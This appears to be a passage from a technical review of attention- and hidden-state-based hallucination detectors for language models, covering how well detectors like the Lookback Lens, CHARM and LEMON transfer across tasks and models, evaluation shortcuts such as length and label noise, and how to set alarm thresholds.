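Chuang and colleagues trained the Lookback Lens on answers to questions and tested it on news summaries, then did the reverse. They repeated the test with hidden states from layer 28. The figures are AUROC:

| Features and text units | Trained on questions, tested on summaries | Trained on summaries, tested on questions |
|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios, marked spans | 85.3% | 82.0% |
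| Hidden states, marked spans | 83.6% | 84.7% |
| Lookback ratios, sliding windows | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| Hidden states, sliding windows | 57.7% | 58.8% |

The Lookback Lens and the hidden-state detector both transfer well when tested on marked spans. On sliding windows, which are used in live detection, the Lookback Lens drops to 66% and the hidden-state detector performs close to chance.

On sliding windows from the task it had learned, the Lookback Lens scored 85% to 87%, so a change of task seems to cost about 20 points. The true cost is probably smaller, because leaked test data probably inflated the same-task scores. Frasca and colleagues avoided this leak and scored single tokens:

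| Detector | Summaries, same task | Summaries, trained on questions | Questions, same task | Questions, trained on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | 74.4% | 68.6% | 71.9% | 62.0% |
| Hidden states, layer 24 | 71.3% | 63.4% | 73.0% | 63.8% |
| CHARM | 75.4% | 64.1% | 74.8% | 65.5% |

Here detectors lose between six and eleven points on a new task. No detector transfers best in both directions. Lookback ratios do best on summaries and worst on questions. CHARM does best on questions, but its AUPR on summaries falls from 22.7% to 12.0% when it is trained only on questions.

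Text length may explain part of the loss. Suppose a head places 0.60 of its attention on the source and the model has written 50 tokens. The head's lookback ratio is 0.13 if the source has 500 tokens and 0.05 if it has 1,500. A task with longer sources therefore lowers the ratio even when the head's share of attention on the source is unchanged, and a detector could wrongly flag the text as hallucinated.

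Volodichev and colleagues tested five published detectors more widely, on the six sources that make up HaluBench. Qwen3-8B read existing answers along with their questions and contexts. Detectors that used one source to choose their heads or layer did not transfer to the others. RAUQ, which needs no labels, and INTRYGUE, which draws partly on attention sinks, did transfer. Fitting on more sources helped little, because each detector still had a single choice of heads or layer. Each source had only 138 to 166 test examples, so small differences between detectors mean little.

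*CrossHallu* (2026) tested whether detectors transfer between English and Arabic questions, using six models. Transfer worked for some models, including Phi4-mini and Ministral, and was hardest when the subject area changed too. Hidden states transferred best, while attention features helped only with certain models and shifts. Together with the mixed results above, these findings give little reason to think that attention features generally transfer better than hidden states.

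### Why heads do not line up between models

A detector such as the Lookback Lens learns one coefficient for each head position, for example head 13 of layer 30. That position has no fixed meaning. Each head uses its attention weights *A* to mix the value vectors *V*, then multiplies the result by its own block *W* of an output matrix. The layer adds up the results. With two heads, its output is:

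*A*₁*V*₁*W*₁ + *A*₂*V*₂*W*₂

Swapping the two heads, along with all their weights, would give *A*₂*V*₂*W*₂ + *A*₁*V*₁*W*₁, which is the same sum. Training therefore doesn't favor any position for a head with a particular function, and two models that start from different random weights will usually have similar heads in different positions. Swapping two layers would change the output, because layers run in sequence. But a layer number means different things in models of different depths, since layer 30 is near the end of a 32-layer model and three quarters of the way through a 40-layer one.

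Bar-Shalom and colleagues measured the mismatch between Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. When describing the restaurant that closes on Mondays, both models wrote that it opens from Monday to Sunday. At the word "Sunday", head 13 of layer 30 had a lookback ratio near the maximum in Llama-2-7B and near zero in Mistral-7B. Across all 1,024 head positions, the correlation between the two models' lookback ratios was 0.04. For 104 hallucinated words that the models shared, the average correlation was 0.07 and the highest was 0.19.

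The words came from different responses, so even two responses from one model would not match perfectly. But detection results confirm that the mismatch is serious. When Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained a lookback classifier on five models and applied it to a sixth, its average AUROC was 51.5%. CHARM averaged 48.1%, and on Mistral-7B's answers to questions it scored 32.8%. A score well below 50% means the detector tended to rate text without hallucinations as riskier than hallucinated text.

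Detectors that use hidden states also transfer poorly between models. *CHORD* (2026) moved three of them between Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral3-8B, whose hidden states all have the same number of dimensions. The detectors worked well on the model they were trained on, but their performance was close to guessing on the other two.

### Mapping one model's heads onto another's

One remedy is to predict the old model's lookback ratios from the new model's. Chuang and colleagues did this to use a detector trained on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, which has 1,024 heads, on LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, which has 1,600. They had the 7B model write responses and ran the 13B model over the same text to get both models' ratios for it. Without needing new hallucination labels, they then fitted a linear regression that predicts each of the 7B model's ratios from all 1,600 of the 13B model's.

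The method amounts to converting the old detector's coefficients. Let *x* be the 13B model's ratios, *M* the fitted matrix and *c* its constants. If the old detector has coefficients *w* and constant *b*, its score on the translated ratios is:

*w* · (*Mx* + *c*) + *b* = (*M*ᵀ*w*) · *x* + (*w* · *c* + *b*)

The right-hand side is an ordinary logistic regression score with 1,600 coefficients, one for each of the 13B model's heads.

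This table compares the translated detector with one trained directly on the 13B model. The figures are AUROC on the 13B model:

| Training task → test task | Marked spans: trained on 13B | Marked spans: translated from 7B | Sliding windows: trained on 13B | Sliding windows: translated from 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions → summaries | 84.0% | 73.5% | 60.4% | 58.8% |
| Summaries → questions | 84.3% | 78.2% | 60.8% | 60.5% |
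| Questions → other questions | 93.3% | 80.6% | 63.7% | 62.4% |

Translation lowers scores by 6 to 13 points on marked spans and by less than 2 on sliding windows. The small drop on sliding windows is less impressive than it looks, because the detector trained directly on the 13B model was already weak there. That detector scored 63.7% when trained and tested on separate questions from the same task, far below the 87.1% that the 7B detector reached when its training and test data could overlap. This gap is further evidence that the 87.1% was inflated.

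The regression has 1,600 coefficients for each of the 7B model's attention heads, about 1.6 million in total, and no penalty on large coefficients. If each of 1,000 summaries supplied one example, the regression could fit them all exactly and still predict poorly on new text. Adding a penalty would be an easy improvement to test. The two models also belong to the same family, so translating between unrelated models may be harder.

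A simpler remedy is to match heads by their average lookback ratios. Bar-Shalom and colleagues first pair layers at the same relative depth, so that layer 16 of 32 corresponds to layer 20 of 40. Within each pair of layers, they match heads to minimize the total difference between their averages. Suppose two heads in the old model average 0.80 and 0.30, and two in the new model average 0.35 and 0.75. Matching them in order gives a total difference of 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. Swapping the order gives 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10, so the method matches 0.80 with 0.75 and 0.30 with 0.35.

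This raised the lookback classifier's average AUROC on unseen models from 51.5% to 57.1%, still below the 59.8% that token probability reached without training. Matching is difficult because two heads can have the same average but do quite different jobs. The test made it harder because the researchers estimated the new model's averages from one response at a time. An operator could instead average over thousands of unlabelled responses, which should give more stable matches and would make the method usable during generation, since the averages would be known in advance.

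### LEMON: ignoring the order of heads

LEMON, which Bar-Shalom and colleagues published in October 2026, avoids matching heads altogether. Its output stays the same when the heads within a layer change places. The simpler of its two versions, which was also the more accurate at detecting hallucinations, applies the same small network *f* to every head, averages the results and passes the average to a final network *g*. For a layer with two heads, whose attention features are *x*₁ and *x*₂, the risk score is:

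*g*( [*f*(*x*₁) + *f*(*x*₂)] / 2 )

Swapping *x*₁ and *x*₂ doesn't change the sum, so it can't change the score. For example, suppose *f* returns the amount by which a value exceeds 0.5, or zero if it does not. With values of 0.9 and 0.1, the average of *f* is (0.4 + 0) / 2 = 0.2 before the swap and (0 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.2 after it. By contrast, a logistic regression with coefficients of +4 and −3 gives 3.6 − 0.3 = 3.3 before the swap and 0.4 − 2.7 = −2.3 after it, which would turn a safe rating into an alarm.

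Applying *f* before averaging keeps information that a plain average would lose. Two heads at 0.5 have the same average as heads at 0.9 and 0.1, but the average of *f* is 0 for the first pair and 0.2 for the second. Averaging also works for any number of heads, so one trained LEMON can monitor a model with 9 heads per layer or one with 40.

The drawback is that LEMON can't learn that a particular head is important. This matters because other detectors lost accuracy when they merged heads whose attention changes in opposite directions. LEMON may recover some of that accuracy because *f* processes each head's behaviour over the whole response so far. For example, *f* could learn to distinguish a head that suddenly stops attending to the prompt from one that never attended to it.

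#### How LEMON processes a response

Like CHARM, LEMON represents text as a graph, but it simplifies the graph first:

1. Discard attention between prompt tokens, and set low attention weights, below a cut-off of 0.1, to zero.
2. Merge all the prompt tokens into one node.
3. Merge the response tokens into windows of eight, labelled by the same rule as in the Lookback Lens.
4. Give each window its tokens' average attention to themselves and the average probability that the model assigned to them.

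The network then passes messages between windows and compares each head's results over time. Like CHARM, LEMON can score text during generation, so it can stop a response midway. Monitoring adds less than 8% to the generation time.

The cut-off is strict, twice as high as CHARM's. Because the weights in each row sum to one, at most ten of them can pass it, so attention spread over many tokens disappears from the graph.

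#### Results on unseen models

Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained LEMON on five models and tested it on a sixth, repeating this until each of the six had been the test model. The table shows AUROC averaged over RAGTruth's three tasks:

| Test model | Token probability | Lookback ratios | Lookback ratios, heads matched | LEMON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 57.8% | 48.8% | 61.3% | 74.9% |
| Llama-2-13B | 52.3% | 53.9% | 54.2% | 75.5% |
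| Mistral-7B | 67.6% | 49.5% | 57.5% | 68.5% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 58.3% | 52.4% | 60.6% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.6% | 54.3% | 50.1% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.1% | 50.0% | 58.7% | 66.3% |
| Mean | 59.8% | 51.5% | 57.1% | 69.4% |

Much of LEMON's success comes from ignoring the order of heads. Replacing its shared network with an ordinary one that treats each position separately lowered the mean to 58.7%.

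Attention seems to account for only about half of LEMON's ten-point lead over raw token probability. A network trained on token probabilities alone reached 64.5%, so the other half seems to come from learning how to use those probabilities.

The test is also easier than the term "unseen model" implies. The six models form three pairs, each from one developer, so LEMON's training always included a model from the same developer as the test model. In a stricter test, the researchers trained LEMON on one model and tested it on the other five. The mean AUROC was only slightly lower, at 66.9%, which suggests that LEMON does not depend heavily on training with a related model.

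Noisy labels may make LEMON look worse than it is. On question answering, it averaged 83.4% on the three models whose outputs humans labelled and 68.8% on the three whose outputs Qwen2.5-32B labelled. The audit of Qwen's labels found that false alarms were common in this task. The three models with Qwen's labels may also be harder to monitor.

#### When some labels are available

Bar-Shalom and colleagues also tested LEMON with a few labelled examples from the new model. They trained a version that produces one number per head, froze it, and used the new labels to fit a logistic regression to those numbers. For comparison, they fitted another logistic regression to plain lookback ratios with the same labels. LEMON's features were 2.2 points better with ten examples, but the much simpler lookback classifier did about as well with more. LEMON is therefore most useful when an operator has few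 or no labelled responses from the new model.

### Swapping detectors between image models

Hu and colleagues swapped the HALMES detectors that they had trained for two image models:

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.3% | 86.4% | 12.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 80.0% | 82.7% | 34.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | InternVL3.5-8B | 90.5% | 87.2% | 19.9% |
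| Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B | 85.7% | 92.9% | 33.6% |

The swapped detectors did far better than guessing, unlike the lookback classifiers that Bar-Shalom and colleagues moved between text models. This is likely because both image models use Qwen3-8B as their language model, so many heads in the same positions probably still serve the same functions. The results therefore provide little evidence about swaps between unrelated image models.

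Even in this favourable case, the false positive rate rose to about 34%, nearly three times the original rate on Qwen3-VL-8B. On InternVL3.5-8B, recall also rose, which suggests that the detector gave the new model higher risk scores overall. A higher threshold could correct some of this increase. On Qwen3-VL-8B, recall fell while false positives increased, so changing the threshold could not restore the original performance.

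### A new task and a new model together

The evidence is weaker when both the task and the model change. Chuang and colleagues used their translated detector to guide the 13B model's writing. This helped when the task stayed the same, but a detector trained on the 7B model's summaries did not significantly improve the 13B model's answers to questions.

LEMON did better in a test on ten sets of responses from models it had not trained on. The questions came from two datasets, Mu-SHROOM and PsiloQA, and the models answered them without any supplied material. LEMON had trained only on responses based on such material, so the test also changed the type of hallucination. Its mean AUROC was 67.7%, compared with 53.8% for token probability.

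That gap partly reflects one odd result. On a version of Pythia-Chat-7B, token probability scored 36.3%, well below guessing, while LEMON scored 77.0%. Without this model, LEMON's mean is 66.6% and token probability's is 55.7%. On Phi-4-mini, LEMON scored lower than token probability, at 55.1% against 59.7%. Each set had only 53 to 100 responses, so the scores for individual models are rough. The comparison also left out the network trained on token probabilities alone, so it is unclear how much attention contributed.

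*Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) found a similar problem with GURI, a detector that uses information about which tokens the model produced rather than attention. GURI beat the new model's own confidence in 17 of 18 swaps when only the model changed, but was no better on average when the dataset changed too.

### What to do when the model is replaced

An operator who replaces a model should train a new detector and not rely on the old one in the meantime. If both models have the same number of layers and heads, the old detector will run without an error and produce scores that look plausible but may be no better than random.

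Retraining is usually affordable, since labelling, the main expense, cost Chuang and colleagues only about $28. Keeping the prompts and sources from the original training set helps, because the new model can respond to the same prompts straight away. Its responses need fresh labels, since it will make different mistakes. If the task has also changed, the training data should come from the new task.

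Token probability can serve as a stopgap because it needs no training. LEMON works better on average, if the operator has already trained it on other models. The operator should test either method on a small labelled sample from the new model before relying on it, because the method that is better on average can be worse for a particular model or task, as the results for Phi-4-mini and Mistral-7B show. The operator should also choose the threshold again, even if the detector still ranks passages well.

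A minor update may not require a new detector, because further training of the same model could leave most heads behaving as before. A quick way to check is to run both versions over the same few hundred responses and correlate each head's lookback ratios. If most heads correlate strongly, the old detector is worth testing on labelled examples. If the correlations are near zero, as they were between Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, retraining the detector is better.

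## Testing the detector and comparing it with other methods

To avoid the leak that probably inflated the published Lookback Lens scores, Frasca and colleagues used a disjoint split, which keeps each response and its prompt together in one set. They scored each token separately:

| Detector | Questions: AUROC | Questions: AUPR | Summaries: AUROC | Summaries: AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 49.8% | 16.2% | 54.4% | 8.2% |
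| Hidden states, layer 24 | 73.0% | 36.2% | 71.3% | 20.3% |
| Lookback ratios, tuned penalty | 71.9% | 34.3% | 74.4% | 19.7% |
| CHARM, attention only | 74.8% | 40.3% | 75.4% | 22.7% |
| CHARM, attention and hidden states | 72.2% | 35.5% | 70.9% | 19.8% |

The lookback AUROCs are 11 to 15 points below those Chuang and colleagues reported for windows, but part of the gap may come from the change of unit. Averaging over eight tokens cancels noise, which should raise AUROC, while counting a window as hallucinated if it contains one bad token should lower it. Scoring windows on the disjoint split would separate the two effects. Frasca and colleagues do not report that test, but a developer whose monitor scores windows should run it.

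Frasca and colleagues suspect that adding hidden states made CHARM worse because attention already carries most of the signal for contextual hallucinations, so the extra inputs mainly add chance patterns for the model to learn.

They also trained on the shorter summarisation examples, up to about 1,200 tokens, and tested on the longest fifth, which ran to about 2,700. Lookback ratios scored 73.9% and CHARM 74.5%, close to their results on the random split. This suggests that both methods can handle longer sources, but it is weaker evidence for longer responses, because most of the tokens in these examples belong to the news article.

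### What AUROC hides when hallucinations are rare

Lookback ratios had a higher AUROC on summaries than on answers to questions, but a much lower AUPR, because hallucinated tokens were rarer in the summaries. Token probability did little better than guessing on either dataset, so its AUPR should be close to the share of tokens that were hallucinated. That suggests a share of roughly 16% in the answers and 7% or 8% in the summaries.

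The AUROC alone does not show how many of the detector's flags would be false alarms. For a rough estimate, suppose the risk scores of sound and hallucinated tokens follow two bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 74.4%, a threshold that catches half the hallucinated tokens also flags about 18% of the sound ones. In 1,000 summary tokens, of which 70 are hallucinated, the detector would flag 35 hallucinated tokens and about 165 sound ones, so roughly five out of six flags would be false alarms.

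The gap between the detectors is also larger in AUPR than in AUROC. On questions, CHARM scores three points higher than lookback ratios in AUROC and six points higher in AUPR. AUPR gives more weight to the tokens with the highest risk scores, which are the ones a monitor would act on.

On film questions, where positives are common, CHARM's AUPR was 92.0%, but a self-attention score that ranked the answers slightly worse than chance still reached 74.6%. Anyone reporting AUPR should also give the share of positives.

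### Accuracy by kind of error

Frasca and colleagues also scored whole responses from Mistral-7B-Instruct on three tasks without a source document. The first asks for facts about films, the second tests whether gender stereotypes mislead the model about whom a pronoun refers to, and the third tests arithmetic. The figures are AUROC:

| Detector | Films | Pronouns | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 58.6% | 64.5% | 54.5% |
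| Hidden states, best of three layers | 77.0% | 76.6% | 78.1% |
| Laplacian eigenvalues | 72.9% | 74.1% | 73.6% |
| CHARM, attention only | 80.3% | 70.4% | 76.5% |
| CHARM, attention and hidden states | 79.7% | 77.8% | 80.8% |

Adding hidden states to CHARM raises its score by seven points on pronouns and four on arithmetic, but doesn't improve it on films. On pronouns, hidden states account for nearly all of the combination's performance, since a plain classifier on hidden states scores within about a point of it. CHARM's graph network also adds little on films, because a logistic regression on averaged self-attention weights scored 78.6% there.

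Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, sorted errors differently. They call a hallucination intrinsic if it conflicts with the input, and extrinsic if the model gets wrong something that its training data covered. In one of their examples, the context states that Google was founded in 2001. If the model answers 1998, it is factually correct, but the answer is still an intrinsic hallucination because it conflicts with the context.

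Hajji and colleagues found that repeated sampling worked for extrinsic hallucinations but generally failed on intrinsic ones, for which attention to the input tokens was better suited. One likely reason for the failure is that a model may misread a passage the same way every time, so its answers agree. The division is not strict, since CHARM beat a sampling method by ten points on the film questions, which test recall. CHARM was trained on labelled examples and the sampling method was not, so training may matter as much as the type of evidence.

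### Rival methods

Accuracy figures from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same method on the same dataset. Semantic entropy, the best-known sampling method, takes several answers from the model, groups them by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. With ten answers, the entropy is 0.50 if they split into groups of eight and two, and 2.30 if all ten differ. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy has an AUROC of 74.2% in one paper, 83.2% in another and 91.0% in a third, all with 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. The prompts, the samples and the rules for marking an answer wrong all vary, so a ten-point lead over a figure from another paper may not show that a method is better.

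In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets under one protocol. They found that access to a model's internals raises the best achievable accuracy but does not guarantee a gain, and that results depend heavily on the task and the model.

#### Token probabilities and live hidden-state probes

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built a detector that scores each token as the model generates it, to find invented names, dates and citations in long answers written from memory. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web to label each entity as supported or not. They then trained a linear probe, a logistic regression on one layer's hidden states, to predict the labels. A stronger version also trains LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights inside the model.

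These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B. LongFact asks for long factual answers, and MATH is a set of mathematics problems.

| Method | LongFact: AUROC | LongFact: recall at 10% false positives | TriviaQA: AUROC | MATH: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (token probability) | 76.0% | 36.2% | 90.2% | 71.4% |
| Entropy of next-token predictions | 74.2% | 28.7% | 93.8% | 78.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 71.9% | 27.4% | 91.0% | 85.2% |
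| Linear probe | 85.4% | 58.8% | 91.8% | 84.5% |
| LoRA probe | 89.4% | 68.0% | 96.5% | 88.5% |

The probes are clearly better on long answers, but on short trivia answers the entropy of the model's predictions beats the linear probe and needs no training. Probes trained only on short answers scored about ten points lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones.

Obeso and colleagues did not test an attention detector, so Frasca and colleagues still provide the best direct comparison of attention with hidden states. The LongFact test is easier than live monitoring in one respect, because it scores only tokens inside entities that the labelling model had already marked.

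#### LAFaCT

*LAFaCT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses hidden states from only the few tokens that matter most. A simple classifier is first trained on the last token's hidden state. DeepLIFT then traces the classifier's output back to the input to measure how much each token contributed. The tokens that contributed most go to a second network. Because this network reads them in both directions, the method needs the complete response.

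LAFaCT averaged 86.3% over five question-answering datasets with Llama-2-7B, against 83.2% for the next best hidden-state method and 64.9% for semantic entropy. It scored 74.4% and 72.7% on news summaries, although the labels for those summaries came from another model. Wang, Li and colleagues also report that LAFaCT beats the Laplacian eigenvalue method.

The detector's average fell to 73.7% when it was tested on each dataset without having been trained on it. SAR, an untrained method that combines sampling with token probabilities, averaged 69.5% in the same comparison. That figure is hard to interpret because an untrained method should score the same here as in the main results, but SAR's score on one medical dataset is 72.3% here and 63.3% there.

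#### A second open model

A detector can instead use the internal signals of a second open model that reads the source and the finished response. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) tested this with seven models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*. Each model's best AUROC on RAGTruth was between 81.4% and 83.7%, so a very small model did nearly as well as a large one.

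They report that two attention signals, each head's attention to the source and its entropy, account for over 88% of feature importance in one of their classifiers. But these signals also make up most of the inputs: 1,568 of 1,647, or 95%, with Qwen2.5-7B. Their share of the importance is therefore roughly what one would expect if the attention inputs were no more useful than the others.

The RAGTruth scores may also be too high. Six models responded to each RAGTruth source, and Singh and colleagues do not mention keeping those responses together when they split the data. On LLM-AggreFact, a collection they left out of training, AUROC was 73% to 77%, and six to nine signals reversed direction, depending on the model. Singh and colleagues attribute this to having cut sources to 1,200 characters in training, while the new sources averaged about 3,000.

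In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) applied probes to the second model's hidden states, using RAGTruth's official split. The probes' AUROC was 87.9% to 89.4% across four reading models. Asking the same models directly whether the response was supported gave only 41.8% to 72.8%, although the researchers tried just one prompt. LettuceDetect, a trained classifier that uses only the text, scored 86.4% on the same responses, and averaging its score with the best probe's raised AUROC to 92.4%.

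Chuang and colleagues argued that a model's attention is more meaningful on text it wrote itself. Hidden states, at least, seem to be nearly as informative when a model reads another model's text. Obeso and colleagues' probes usually lost only two to four points in that setting. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) reports that an outside model locates the start of a hallucination at least as well as the model that wrote it.

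#### Access and accuracy

The film questions are the only benchmark here on which one team tested attention, hidden states, token probability and repeated sampling together:

| Evidence | What the operator needs | When a score is available | AUROC on film questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (CHARM) | The model's attention weights, labelled examples | During generation | 80.3% |
| Hidden-state probe | The model's hidden states, labelled examples | During generation | 77.0% |
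| Token probability | Probabilities, which some closed models supply | During generation | 58.6% |
| Semantic entropy | Several answers to each question, usually with probabilities | After generation | 70.1% |
| LAFaCT | The model's weights and hidden states, labelled examples | After generation | Not tested |
| Second open model | The source and the response, labelled examples | After generation | Not tested |

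For closed models, the realistic choices are sampling, a second model or a text classifier. Operators of open models who want to stop a response midway can use attention, hidden states or token probabilities. The disjoint-split results give little reason to choose attention over hidden states on accuracy alone.

### Does attention explain the output?

The lookback ratio depends on the assumption that a head's weights show which tokens the model used. Researchers have disputed this since at least 2019, when Jain and Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation*. They studied small text classifiers and found that attention often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance. They could also replace the weights with very different ones and get almost the same prediction.

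Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights for one input at a time while holding the rest of the model fixed, although a model learns its attention together with its other parameters. They trained whole models to produce misleading weights, then used those weights to guide a simpler classifier. The misleading weights helped the classifier less than the original ones did, which suggests that the original weights carried information about the task.

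Different attention weights can give the same output because a head outputs a weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors. If two tokens have the same value vector *v*, weights of 0.5 and 0.1 contribute 0.5*v* + 0.1*v* = 0.6*v*, and so do weights of 0.1 and 0.5. The attention rows differ, but the model does the same thing next.

A second problem, which matters more for the lookback ratio, is that beyond the first layer each token's hidden state contains information from earlier tokens. Suppose the model copies "9%" from a source and later attends to its own copy. It is still using the source, but the lookback ratio counts this as attention to generated text.

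Attention can still predict errors. A detector needs a dependable correlation, and the disjoint-split results show one. Van Dijk calls attention divergence an "interpretable" signal of uncertainty, but accurate prediction isn't enough to support that claim. An operator has good grounds to tell a user that a flagged passage resembles earlier hallucinations, but much weaker grounds to say that the model ignored the source.

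### Checking for shortcuts

A detector can also score well by detecting something that merely correlates with hallucination, most likely response length, token position or the labelling model's biases.

#### Response length

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared several detectors with baselines that use only the length of the answer. These are average AUROCs over three question-answering datasets:

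| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 77.3% | 73.2% |
| Perplexity | 78.4% | 63.5% |
| EigenScore (hidden states of several answers) | 74.7% | 69.4% |
| Length of one answer | 67.1% | 69.3% |
| Average length of several answers | 72.1% | 71.3% |
| Variation in length between answers | 75.1% | 61.0% |

On Mistral-7B, the average length of several answers beats every method in the table except semantic entropy. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 on one model and 0.89 on the other, so it may largely measure length. The study did not test lookback ratios.

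Answer length can matter even more in long-form tasks. *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, reports an AUROC of 84.3% using length alone. Adding the model's confidence, the type of question and the type of case raised it only to 85.8%. But length did not help on narrow questions with uniformly short answers.

A developer should therefore train a baseline on response length alone, then test the detector on responses of similar length. Rathmayr and colleagues did both. The length baseline scored 66.4% on RAGTruth, and comparing only responses of similar length lowered their best probe's score from 89.4% to 88.1%, so length explains little of the probe's accuracy. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) splits its results into four length bands, and its detector scored between 95.5% and 98.0% across them.

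Mixing responses from different models can create a similar shortcut. In RAGTruth's test set, 9.3% of GPT-4's responses contain a hallucination, compared with 55.8% of Mistral-7B's, so a detector can gain accuracy on the mixed data by recognising which model wrote a response. Rathmayr and colleagues' best probe scored 89.4% on the full mixture but averaged 85.7% when they tested each model's responses separately.

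#### Token position

Token position is a greater risk for attention detectors, because the lookback ratio and several other features change gradually as a response gets longer. Suppose 5% of tokens are hallucinated in the first half of each response and 15% in the second half. A rule that gives every token in the second half a higher risk score would have an AUROC of 64% without using attention. An attention detector with an AUROC of 74% would therefore beat guessing by 24 points but this baseline by only ten.

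Frasca and colleagues do not report a position-only baseline. Training a logistic regression on the token's position and the lengths of the source and the response so far would provide one with little work. A stricter check is to pair hallucinated tokens with non-hallucinated ones at similar positions, as the Role-Break study did for images.

#### Errors in the labels

Random labelling errors pull AUROC towards 50%. Let *A* be the detector's true AUROC, *u* the share of passages labelled hallucinated that really are, and *v* the share of passages labelled sound that are actually hallucinated. If the errors have nothing to do with the detector's scores, then:

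measured AUROC = 0.5 + (*u* − *v*)(*A* − 0.5)

Obeso and colleagues tested their labelling method on passages with planted errors. It found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of unchanged entities. At these error rates, *u* − *v* cannot exceed about 0.65, however common hallucinations are, so even a perfect detector would score no more than about 82%. But the two probes scored 85% and 89% on LongFact. Either the labels on real responses are better than the planted errors suggest, or the probes have learned to repeat some of the labelling model's mistakes. Only a test set with careful human labels could show which explanation is right.

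Automatic scoring rules can be much worse. Many studies use ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, and mark an answer as hallucinated if its score is too low. *The Illusion of Progress* compared ROUGE and GPT-4o-mini with human judgements on 200 answers, chosen to include many on which the two disagreed. Humans confirmed 40% of the errors that ROUGE flagged and 74% of those that GPT-4o-mini flagged. ROUGE also gave low scores to nearly all answers over 100 tokens, right or wrong, so a detector that tracks length looks more accurate when tested against ROUGE labels. With Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, perplexity had an AUROC of 85.2% under ROUGE labels and 58.4% under GPT-4o-mini labels.

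#### Clues in the dataset

A dataset's wording can also give away the answer. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found in *PARALLAX* that a simple measure of word overlap reached an AUROC of 98% on HaluEval, the paired dataset that Chuang and colleagues avoided. This casts doubt on the scores of over 99% that Singh and colleagues report on HaluEval.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also tested 22 detectors on RAGTruth, where word overlap does not reveal which responses are hallucinated. All of them scored between 43% and 57%, far below the 88% to 89% that Rathmayr and colleagues obtained. The amount of training data may partly explain the gap. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained on 400 responses from a sample of 500, while Rathmayr and colleagues trained on 15,090 and still had to prevent overfitting by reducing the number of inputs or tuning the penalty on large coefficients. But that would not explain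 why methods with no training also failed. Until someone runs both protocols on the same responses, a developer should treat high RAGTruth scores as provisional and rely on a labelled sample of the model's own output.

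## Setting the threshold for intervention

A detector only ranks passages by risk, and the threshold determines which ones trigger an intervention. The best threshold depends on how common hallucinations are and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

### When hallucinations are rare

If 5% of passages are hallucinated, a detector with 86% recall and a 13% false positive rate, close to the HALMES figures for Qwen3-VL-8B, would have a precision of only 26%. Of 1,000 passages, 50 would be hallucinated, and the detector would flag 43 of them. It would also flag about 123 of the other 950, so only 43 of its roughly 166 flags would be correct.

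In general, if *π* is the share of passages that are hallucinated, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then:

precision = *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

For half the flags to be right at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall from 13% to 4.5%.

The value of *π* depends on the unit that the monitor scores. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) reports that only 4.16% of tokens in the RAGTruth test set are hallucinated, but 943 of the 2,700 responses (35%) contain at least one hallucination. With 86% recall and a 13% false positive rate, 22% of flags on tokens would be correct, compared with 78% of flags on whole responses. An operator should therefore estimate *π* from the system's own traffic, using the same unit as the monitor. Training data are a poor guide because developers often balance hallucinated and non-hallucinated examples.

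### When the monitor checks repeatedly

A monitor that scores every token has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each check on a sound response has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one alarm in *m* checks is 1 − 0.99^*m*. For 200 checks, that is 87%. Checking a 200-token response every eight tokens reduces the number of checks to 25 and the chance to 22%.

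Real scores are correlated, so false alarms tend to bunch together in fewer responses. On sound text, Itkin found a correlation of 0.94 between scores one token apart and estimated a correlation time of about 22 tokens. By that measure, 200 tokens count as about nine independent checks, which would give a 9% chance of an alarm. This estimate is rough because correlation time is a poor guide to rare high scores. It is safer to run the monitor on a few hundred sound responses and count how many trigger an alarm.

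Keeping false alarms rare makes it hard to catch hallucinations early. Itkin tested detectors that used text statistics, token probabilities and a measure of whether the source supports the text, but not attention. With thresholds that allowed one false alarm per 100 non-hallucinated tokens, most of them caught at most about 30% of hallucinations. The best one took 11 to 13 tokens to flag the hallucinations it caught. Hallucinated spans in RAGTruth average about 11 tokens, so its alarm would typically come just as the span was ending.

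Part of the low recall may come from alarms that fire too early. When measuring delay, Itkin treats an alarm that fires before the hallucination starts like a miss. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, a monitor will often have fired before a hallucination that starts at token 80. This could explain why the best detector's recall rose from 19% to 32% as the allowed false alarms fell from one in 50 tokens to one in 200, even though a stricter limit would normally lower recall.

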